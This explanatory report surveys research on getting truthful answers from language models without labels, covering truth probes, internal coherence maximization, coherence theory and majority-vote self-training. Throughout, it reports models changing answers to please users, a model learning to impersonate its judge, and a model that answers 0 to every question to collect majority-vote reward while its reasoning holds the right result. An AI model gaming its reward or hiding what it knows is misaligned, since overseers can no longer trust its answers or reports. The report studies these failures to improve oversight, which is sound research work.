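The results are encouraging evidence that knowledge can survive training that rewards false answers. But half of the quirky models' training still rewarded true answers, so training favored keeping that knowledge. A model trained only on approval gets no Alice prompts and may get no clear signal of when its grader is wrong.

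### Truth probes on new tasks

Much of the research since then has used probes trained on labeled examples. If people can label only easy questions, a probe must also work on hard ones to be useful. Results so far depend on the model, the task and the reason a statement is false.

More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, across six topics. On Llama-2-7B the probes did no better than chance on any topic, while on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they beat chance on all six. Beating chance is a low bar, but earlier researchers had attributed the failure on negated statements to the probes, and this result suggests that much of it comes from the models.

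Tasks that require several steps remain difficult. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, April 2026) reported tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Probes fitted on simple facts about cities also worked on negated and combined facts, but not on counting how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe fitted on a two-city version of the counting task scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. One fitted on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was present but represented differently.

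The most relevant result for a model trained on approval is that probes for truth can fail when truth and the user's approval conflict. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter chat model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements worked well across facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting cases in which the model changed its answer to match the user's.

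The model still represented the difference, since a single probe fitted on every kind of falsehood, including the changed answers, worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary probes detected the changed answers better in the base model (0.74) than in the model trained as a chat assistant (0.62). Training a model to please people may therefore make it represent agreeable falsehoods less like other falsehoods, which makes them harder for a general probe to detect.

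*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that answer falsely because training rewarded them for it. Probes fitted only on prompts where the model complied almost completely reversed true and false on prompts where it deceived. Probes fitted on a mixture of both kinds of prompt separated true from false perfectly. Both results suggest including disagreement cases when fitting the probe. But someone has to know the right answers to those cases, a requirement CCS was meant to avoid.

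Probes trained on labels can also learn shortcuts, such as associating longer answers with correct ones. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea of contrast pairs to prevent this. They added "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to tell whether the added word was right. A long answer appears equally often with the right and the wrong word, so its length doesn't help the probe. After training on one set of trivia questions, these probes scored 0.68–0.74 on a second set and 0.57–0.68 on a third. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, but a score of 0.7 still means ranking a false answer above a true one 30% of the time. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a similar limit in medicine, where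 probes worked within a dataset but did not transfer reliably to others.

### From reading a model to training it

CCS leaves the model unchanged and adds a probe as a second source of answers, so it doesn't train the model to tell the truth. A developer who wanted to use a probe's output as a training score would need a probe that can judge whole answers, not just yes-or-no questions, and that stays accurate as training changes the answers.

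*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes fitted on labels to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, by reinforcement learning. One probe flags claims in the model's answer that may be false, and the model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each one. Other probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and those scores provide the reward. Scoring a response this way costs about a ninetieth as much as using the larger model that supplied the labels.

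The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it improved what followed and accounted for 35, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. If they read those of the model in training, that model could earn a high score by changing its activations without making its answers any truer. Even with a frozen copy, the model can still learn to write text that the probes misjudge, as the mathematics model in the first section learned to impersonate its judge.

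The labels also came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to check each claim. The probes can pick up Gemini's systematic mistakes, so in this system a probe is an approximation of the grader that takes less compute to run. An unsupervised probe would not be trained on the grader's labels, but it might still track what the grader would label true.

Accuracy is a further obstacle. At 71.2%, CCS would misjudge 288 of 1,000 questions, compared with 80 for the grader in the earlier example. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. A developer could then have people investigate the questions on which the probe and the grader disagree. If the probe's mistakes were unrelated to the grader's, people would have to investigate about 322 questions to find about 57 of the grader's 80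 errors.

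## Internal coherence maximization

CCS checks whether a model's answers to a single question are consistent, and any yes-or-no property can pass that check. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which adds a check across questions. The model should be able to predict each answer from the answers to all the others. Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study in which models trained on approval misled human judges.

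ICM produces a list of claims, each labeled "True" or "False", without reading the model's activations. Developers then train the model on that list as if people had written it.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM needs a collection of unlabeled claims and a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on graded answers. It gives any set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

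*P*(*D*) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other labeled claims as examples, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms. The total is 0 if the model gives every hidden label a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as the labels get harder to predict.

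*I*(*D*) counts contradictions, using rules simple enough to apply to a whole dataset. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be true, and if response A is better than B, B can't be better than A. Without such rules, a search could get an excellent score by labeling everything "True".

The weight α starts at 50, so the score depends mostly on predictability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, which lowers the score by 2 points. The score falls by the same amount if the probability of a single label drops from 90% to 86.5%. Because contradictions lower the score so little, Wen and colleagues found that searching for a high score still left many of them, and added a separate step to repair them.

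### One labeling step

A set of 2,560 claims has far too many possible labelings to try them all. ICM instead gives random labels to about eight claims and then works through the rest one at a time. Suppose one of those random labels marks "Bats are blind" as True. The next step could go like this:

1. **Choose a claim.** The program draws "Bats can see". It favors unlabeled claims that are logically related to a labeled one, making them about 100 times as likely to come up.
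2. **Label it.** The model reads the eight labeled claims and then the new one, followed by the words "I think this Claim is". It finds "True" more likely than "False", so the new claim gets the label True.
3. **Repair contradictions.** Both claims about bats are now marked True. The program scores each combination of labels that the rules allow and keeps the best, which here changes "Bats are blind" to False.
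4. **Accept or reject.** Before the step, suppose the model gave seven of the labels a probability of 80% and the wrong one 30%, for a score of −138. Afterwards it gives all nine labels 85%, for a score of −73. The score has risen, so the program keeps both changes.

The program repairs contradictions before comparing scores so that a correct new label can replace an older wrong one. Otherwise, it might reject the new label simply for conflicting with existing ones.

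The program sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, with probability e^(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the change in score and *T* is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. This makes the search less likely to get stuck with a poor start. The program can return to claims it has already labeled, and it took between two and four steps per label on average. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started with all the labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

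### Two coherent answers to four questions

A high score shows that the labels follow some idea the model can recognize. That idea could be truth, but it could also be what most people believe. Consider four common misconceptions:

| Question | Correct answer | Popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can bats see? | Yes | No, they are blind |
| How much of the brain do people use? | Nearly all of it | About 10% |
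| Does sugar make children hyperactive? | No | Yes |
| Can people see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | No | Yes |

Labeling the table's eight claims by truth marks the four correct answers True and the four popular ones False, while labeling them by popular belief does the opposite. Neither labeling contains a contradiction. A well-read model could also learn either pattern from examples, since seven claims labeled by popular belief strongly suggest the label of the eighth.

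Suppose the model gives each hidden label a probability of 90% under the labeling based on truth and 95% under the one based on popular belief. With α at 50, the scores are

- truth: 50 × 8 × ln 0.90 = −42;
- popular belief: 50 × 8 × ln 0.95 = −21;
- a patternless mixture, with each label at 50%: 50 × 8 × ln 0.50 = −277.

ICM would clearly reject the mixture and select popular belief. If the first two percentages were swapped, it would select truth. ICM therefore rules out many arbitrary labelings that would satisfy CCS, but it keeps whichever labeling the model can predict most easily.

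The words "I think this Claim is" should steer the model toward truth, because it has learned what "true" usually means. But people also call their false beliefs "true". In most datasets the correct and popular answers usually agree, so most labels don't show the model which is meant. As with the grader that made 80 errors, only the cases where the two answers differ can distinguish them, and the model may favor either answer in those cases.

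A model can support several coherent labelings, and Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use coherence to recover the values of different personas from a base model. They report that this works as well as training on correct labels for each persona. This is useful to a developer who wants to represent many points of view, but it also means that a developer who wants the truth could get a coherent account of someone else's opinions instead.

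### What ICM achieved without labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, using base models from the Llama 3.1 family. For TruthfulQA, the model judges whether proposed answers to questions about common misconceptions are correct. For GSM8K, it checks solutions to school mathematics problems. For Alpaca, it compares two responses to a user's request and picks the more helpful and harmless one. In the last task, the model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one the man wrote. The researchers chose this task because language models are much better at it than people.

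| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

ICM performed within about a point of correct labels on every task that had them. The researchers were suspicious of results this good, so they reran the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code.

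The test of predicting a blogger's gender from a post is the best evidence that ICM can go beyond human judgment. Five people hired to do the task were right about 60% of the time, while ICM was right almost 80% of the time. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the scores measured accuracy rather than anyone's approval. But the task may be unusually easy for ICM, because people rarely write down their guesses about who wrote a blog post. A base model's training data therefore contains far fewer mistakes of this kind than common misconceptions, such as the claim that bats are blind.

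The Alpaca figure is harder to interpret as a measure of truth. Its test labels are majority votes of four people, so ICM's 68.0% means it predicted the group's preferences slightly better than a model trained on labels from one person per comparison.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than chance, because the preference wasn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. A developer can't use ICM to teach a model something new, or to make it apply a personal taste that the prompt doesn't state.

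ICM's labels produced better models than equally accurate labels in which the researchers had placed the errors at random. Mahbub and colleagues similarly found that coherent examples generalized better than incoherent ones of equal accuracy. Coherence is an advantage when the labels follow roughly the right idea, but it would also help a misconception spread to new questions, as systematic grader errors did in Yue and Vance's experiments.

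### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest experiment trained a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The original search was too slow for this, and the long conversations would not all fit in one prompt. Wen and colleagues instead split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part it hadn't seen. Repeating this for each part favors labels that a model can predict from the others, without putting every example in its prompt.

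The method labeled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure approval rather than how often the answers were true. The result shows that ICM can replace a large set of human labels while keeping the average score from an existing grader about the same.

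People still wrote the description of a good response, and Wen and colleagues say that people would also have to check whether the model had understood it as intended.

ICM's advantage over human labels did not grow when the model was stronger. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account from June 2025, that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with ICM beat its human-supervised counterpart. In later tests with 5,000 examples, ICM's reward model was slightly better than the human-supervised one on Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the gap on Sonnet came from two difficult test sets, where the model had learned something from human labels that ICM did not bring out. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are far better than people at the tasks.

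### How much of this needs ICM?

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM matter. It started with a simple baseline, a prompt containing a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can help because they show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of using correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels.

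Their best simple method combines two pieces of ICM:

- **Bootstrapping:** the model labels a batch of claims with no examples. Some of those labels become the examples for a second batch, and so on.
- **Consistency:** after each round, a program removes contradictions by trusting the label about which the model is most confident.

This method never calculates mutual predictability, although labeling each claim in light of the others may raise it indirectly. With prompts, it closed 83–100% of the gap. When the researchers used it to fine-tune models, it closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. ICM's high accuracy on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that its elaborate search helps. In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of the follow-up project came to doubt that mutual predictability contributed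 much.

The baselines had also been too low because Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of a word. Shrivastava and colleagues corrected the prompt and found that the model scored about 75% on authors' gender without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. Correct labels raised this only to about 78%, so an unsupervised method could add little.

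With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach the model new things, whereas these methods only bring out what it has already learned. They did not test ICM with this many examples.

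### Leaked answers and a failed rerun

TruthfulQA is the most interesting test for ICM because its questions separate truth from popular belief, so a model that labeled by popular belief should do badly. ICM scored 90.9%, but the consistency rule may have revealed some of the answers, so the score may be weaker evidence that ICM found the truth than it appears.

Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava and colleagues report that the version actually used grouped the answers to each question by their correct labels. All the right answers had to get one label, and all the wrong answers the other. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. These three had to be either all True or all False, so a model that recognizes London as wrong labels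 Rome and Moscow correctly without knowing anything about them. It could even work out that all three are False because three different cities can't all be the biggest.

The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, because accuracy was only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues ran TruthfulQA without the consistency rule, which is the fairer test. TruthfulQA is also limited under any rules, because it consists of misconceptions that people have already noticed and corrected in writing, and a base model can learn from those corrections. It has no such help with errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones developers most need an unsupervised method to find.

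Shrivastava and colleagues then tried to reproduce ICM with its official code, after checking their settings with the original team. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, slightly below chance, before the program had finished labeling 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

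Stopping at 75% would have avoided the collapse, but only someone with the correct labels could know when to stop. Accuracy rose and then fell even though the program accepted or rejected labels according to the score throughout, which shows that the score is not the same as accuracy. One member of the original team had independently reproduced ICM's original results, but outsiders using the published code could not.

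The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Checking a new label means predicting every existing label again, so ten times as many labels require about a hundred times as much computing. It takes at least about 33,000 readings of a prompt to produce 256 labels, and at least 3.3 million to produce 2,560. The smaller job took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end chips, while their bootstrapping method labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

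### When something is more noticeable than truth

All the tasks so far favored unsupervised methods, because truth or helpfulness was the most obvious thing to sort by. In February 2026 Canavan and colleagues built datasets where it wasn't. They tested CCS, several other probes and various prompting methods, including bootstrapped prompts. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it had given similar accuracy with much less compute. Their results show what is likely to go wrong with ICM, but ICM's search for mutually predictable labels could make it more or less vulnerable than bootstrapping.

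One dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers added a sentence in which the user admits to being unsure but says that a professor gave a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Labeling the solutions by which one the professor agrees with is coherent, and it is easier than checking the arithmetic. Changing the punctuation of one solution reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense reduced it by less than 2.

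Cluster normalization, which had reduced similar distractions for CCS in Laurito and colleagues' tests, made no appreciable difference here.

Another dataset contained political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method sorted the statements mainly by leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and almost every method still did when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. The only exceptions were some probes that combined many directions in the model's activations.

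This matters for ICM because its main defense against popular belief is the wording of the prompt. In the misconception example, the word "True" was supposed to tip the model towards truth. Here the prompt explicitly asked about factual correctness, and that wasn't enough. Bootstrapped prompting did better on a third dataset, made up of online comments. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the other methods tended to pick out toxic comments at least as much as explicit ones, but bootstrapped prompting mostly followed the instruction.

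The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics answers and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total spread in scores came from differences among the mathematics answers. A method that treated both kinds of claim identically would get 50%, and one that gave every opinion the same middling score could approach 100%. No unsupervised method reached 60%, even though some ranked right and wrong mathematics answers well.

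Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarize the same experiments in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and add that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels were coherent, but there was no fact for them to match. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) apply ICM itself to moral judgments, partly because people's moral frameworks differ too much for anyone to write an uncontroversial answer key. The political result suggests caution about treating such labels as moral knowledge, since they may show only which moral outlook is easiest for the model to apply consistently.

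Canavan and colleagues also tried combining unsupervised methods with one another, and with probes trained on easy questions that people can label. The combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. The researchers worry most that a failure could go unnoticed. A developer would use these methods where nobody has the right answers, so nobody could measure how much the professor or the political slant had reduced accuracy.

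In the same forum discussion, the mentor who doubted mutual predictability described the decisive test, which would use an AI that knows very well what people want to hear but believes something different. The professor's endorsement is a partial version of this test, since the prompt openly includes the preferred answer. In a harder version, the model would have to infer what people want from everything it has read, as it could infer the 80 errors of a familiar grader.

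### Why coherence might lead to truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) uses the idea of compression to give a mathematical account of why methods like ICM work. A set of answers that follows a few general principles takes less information to describe than a set of unrelated guesses, and simple descriptions tend to generalize better.

In internal coherence maximization, the coherence of a set of answers is the log probability of the whole set. This equals the log probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, plus that of the third given the first two, and so on. For example, suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise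 on burgers, at 35%, and so is ketchup on fries. Answering each question separately would therefore favor mustard and ketchup over mayonnaise, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer because it is the most common combination.

ICM differs slightly from Qiu and colleagues' measure because it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose that only 1% of people choose mayonnaise, but they always put it on both fries and burgers, and the other four combinations share the remaining 99%. Mayonnaise on either food then predicts mayonnaise on the other with certainty, so this pair gets a perfect mutual predictability of 0. Qiu and colleagues' measure gives it a poor score because so few people choose it. ICM's predictability score can therefore be high for a rare set of beliefs that support one another, as in a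 conspiracy theory. With thousands of questions the two measures become more alike, since the penalty for choosing an unlikely set of beliefs applies only once.

### What the theory proves

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a developer who has some labeled questions and looks for answers that match those labels and are also coherent. With probability 1 − δ, the result satisfies

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*]

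Here *N* is the number of labeled questions. *G* is roughly twice the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers, given the model's existing predictions. The higher the probability the model already assigns to the correct answers, the smaller *G* is and the stronger the guarantee.

The guarantee is weak in practice, even for a very good model. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them labeled, and the model gives each correct answer a probability of 99% after seeing the earlier ones. Describing the answers then takes 145 bits. With δ at 5%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 23%. Actual accuracy could be far higher, but 23% is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

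By a further theorem, in the worst cases, the best starting point for measuring coherence is the model that most closely matches the process that produced the data. Qiu and colleagues take this as a reason to use a pretrained model. They add that this optimizes only a lower bound on accuracy, and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of favoring simple answers.

ICM has no labeled questions, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover it. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model in effect already contains the labels, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. They conjecture that maximizing coherence alone would then give the same result under certain conditions, and support this with an informal argument. But "accuracy" in this part of the theory means agreement with the process that produced the data, which for human writing includes people's misconceptions.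 The theory explains how coherence could recover the pattern behind human text, but not how it could recover the truth where the two disagree.

Qiu and colleagues discuss this danger, which they call "coherent-but-false" answers. They reply that most falsehoods conflict with something in the pretraining data and so lose coherence. They say this defense requires the truth to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. That bar seems too low, because the method looks for the most coherent set it can find, so the truth has to be more coherent than its best rival. In the example of the four misconceptions, the truth scored −42, far above the patternless mixture at −277 but below popular belief at −21. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether a model contains enough information to single out one answer.

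### Early experiments on coherence

Their most promising experiment tested whether coherence could expose deliberate errors. They prompted GPT-5 to write honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and also incorrect but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one individually. The researchers then took groups of about five related solutions and measured how much the solutions in each group helped the small model predict the others. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure.

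A false solution has to avoid or contradict facts that related solutions use, which could explain the result. Qiu and colleagues argue that sounding plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. That may hold for mathematics, where a false step soon contradicts another result. It is less convincing for widespread beliefs, which people have had generations to make consistent with one another. GPT-5 was also only told to deceive, whereas a model trained against the coherence measure might learn to pass it.

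Another experiment compared different kinds of models as judges of coherence. It measured the quality of other models' answers by those models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the response they prefer. As the judges grew larger, base models' coherence scores agreed more closely with these ratings, while models trained as chat assistants improved least. This fits the earlier finding that chat training makes agreeable falsehoods harder for probes to detect, although the experiment compared coherence with approval rather than truth.

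Optimizing too much for coherence can also make answers worse. Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly rewrite its answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but choosing that round requires the answer key. In early versions, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of poor answers, and the researchers had to keep mixing in fresh answers from the original model to prevent this.

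In a final experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds of rewriting, the science answers took on the style of the emotional ones. One described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The model had settled on a single voice for all sixteen questions, which made its answers more coherent but did not make the account of photosynthesis more accurate. Qiu and colleagues say they picked a setup where the effect was especially clear, and they measured only style.

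## Majority-vote self-training

Internal coherence maximization compares a model's answers to different questions. A simpler test of consistency is whether the model gives the same answer when it gets the same question again. Majority-vote self-training turns that test into a reward, so it needs no answer key and no other grader. The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues (2025) proposed in *TTRL*. It trains a model on the same unlabeled questions that will later test it:

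1. The model writes several separate responses to a question, often 16 or more, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Every response that ends in that answer earns 1, and every other response earns 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely.

Zuo and colleagues report that majority-vote self-training performs almost as well as training on the correct answers. Other researchers have found that it can make a model confidently wrong.

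### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose a model gets one question right 55% of the time. With enough responses, the right answer wins the vote and the average reward is 0.55. The training algorithm subtracts that average, leaving +0.45 for right responses and −0.55 for wrong ones, the same values an answer key would give.

On a second question, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer now wins the vote, and the rewards differ from those of an answer key:

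| Response | Share of responses | Majority-vote reward, minus average | Answer-key reward, minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | −0.45 | +0.60 |
| Popular wrong answer | 45% | +0.55 | −0.40 |
| Other wrong answers | 15% | −0.45 | −0.40 |

Training makes the popular wrong answer more common, so it wins later votes more easily. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposition about model collapse, which states that if *y*\* is the answer the model is most likely to give, training on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of *y*\* to 1. The model therefore ends up right 100% of the time on the first question. On the second, the wrong answer rises from 45% to 100% of its answers.

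This happens because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote, so it gets the full reward whether or not the answer is true. The proposition treats each question separately and assumes that the most likely answer keeps winning the vote. Real training can depart from both assumptions, sometimes with better results.

### Answering 0 to everything

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 training steps.

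By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain strength, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its reasoning, then answered 0. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it wrote the right formula in its reasoning and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other responses to the same question also ended in 0. Rahman and colleagues print only these two examples. Zhang and colleagues had warned of this exact trick ten months earlier.

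Before training, the model's most common answer to the sugar question was probably not 0. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so it can learn one habit that wins the vote on all of them. The reasoning also shows that the model still had some knowledge of science but had stopped reporting it.

In the same study, only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work on the base version of that model by first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 solutions with written-out reasoning. Solutions without the reasoning didn't help. However, they had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so their method needed known answers before the voting began.

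### Why wrong votes can still train well

On a single question, a majority vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often, so it is puzzling that training on these votes often teaches models to solve problems they used to get wrong. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a mathematics-focused model's majority answer was right on 66.4% of 500 problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on separate practice questions and measured 67.8% accuracy on the same 500 problems with majority-vote rewards, compared with 67.4% using an answer key and a standard algorithm.

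Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. At each step, the training algorithm works out how the rewards for each question would change the model's weights, adds these changes together and applies the total. With 64 or more questions in a step, a question's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions account for the rest. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

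To test this, they scored the same responses by majority vote and by reference answers, then compared the directions of the two resulting updates using the cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After they corrected for chance variation in which questions were drawn, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. In the first batch for their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the combined update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

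A hundred errors in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times the size of one, because they mostly cancel, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred. Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula for misdirection, the size of the sideways part of an update relative to the correct update. If a single error is about as large as a single correct contribution, the formula becomes

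misdirection² = *w* × [1 + (*wB* − 1)κ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ]

Here *B* is the number of questions in a step, and *w* is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The average cosine between the correct contributions of two questions is ρ, which was measured at about 0.02, and κ is the average cosine between two errors. Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong. If the errors are unrelated (κ = 0), increasing the number of questions from 256 to 2,560 reduces misdirection from 0.22 to 0.08. If the errors are as similar to each other as the correct contributions are (κ = 0.02), the same increase reduces it only from 0.35 to 0.31, and no number of questions brings it below 0.30.

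They also deliberately corrupted some of the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in one version at random and in the other by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Reward | Rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Random errors | 30.8% | 1.036 |
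| Errors by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The estimates can exceed 1 by chance. In the last row, more than two thirds of the rewards are correct, yet the update points slightly away from the truth. Yue and Vance found a similar contrast between random and systematic grader errors.

Rahman and colleagues added some support by replacing a share of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With 30% replaced, accuracy on new questions stayed close to normal for most models. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above. The Qwen results are weaker evidence, because earlier research found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

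Majority-vote training produced a weaker model than training with reference answers, even though it matched the right direction at each step. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was right on 74.7% of the 500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority-vote training and 84.5% with reference answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 and 26.2 points respectively. Of the 66 hardest-level problems where the majority answer was wrong before majority-vote training, 13 had a right one afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Almost none of these problems were in the training data, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

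Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the remaining gap. Doubling the number of questions per step didn't close it, and the errors built up across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The vote also became a worse guide to accuracy during training. The reward exceeded accuracy by 9 points at first and by 15 points later.

Their runs were also far shorter than the 500 steps that preceded the collapse in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Answering 0 is the same error on every question, so adding questions can't average it out. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail for the same reason on widespread misconceptions, although they tested only mathematics. The habit of giving the popular answer would win the vote on questions as different as those about bats, brains and sugar.

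### How a close vote is settled

On the second question, where 40% of responses are right and 45% give the same wrong answer, the model has a better chance of learning the right answer than the collapse proposition implies. If the model writes 16 responses for each vote and a coin toss settles ties, the right answer wins about 41% of the first votes. A few early wins could make it more common than the wrong answer, and later votes would then favor it.

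Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the chance of this. In the simplest case, a model can adjust each answer's probability independently. When the training steps are small, the runner-up then takes over with a probability of about

1 − Φ(*g* / (σ√η))

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The leader's initial advantage is *g*, which here is ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.12. The step size is η, and σ measures the luck in the votes. An exact tie gives each answer a 50% chance. Smaller steps help the leader because luck has more votes over which to even out. In one of their simulated examples, with eight responses per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

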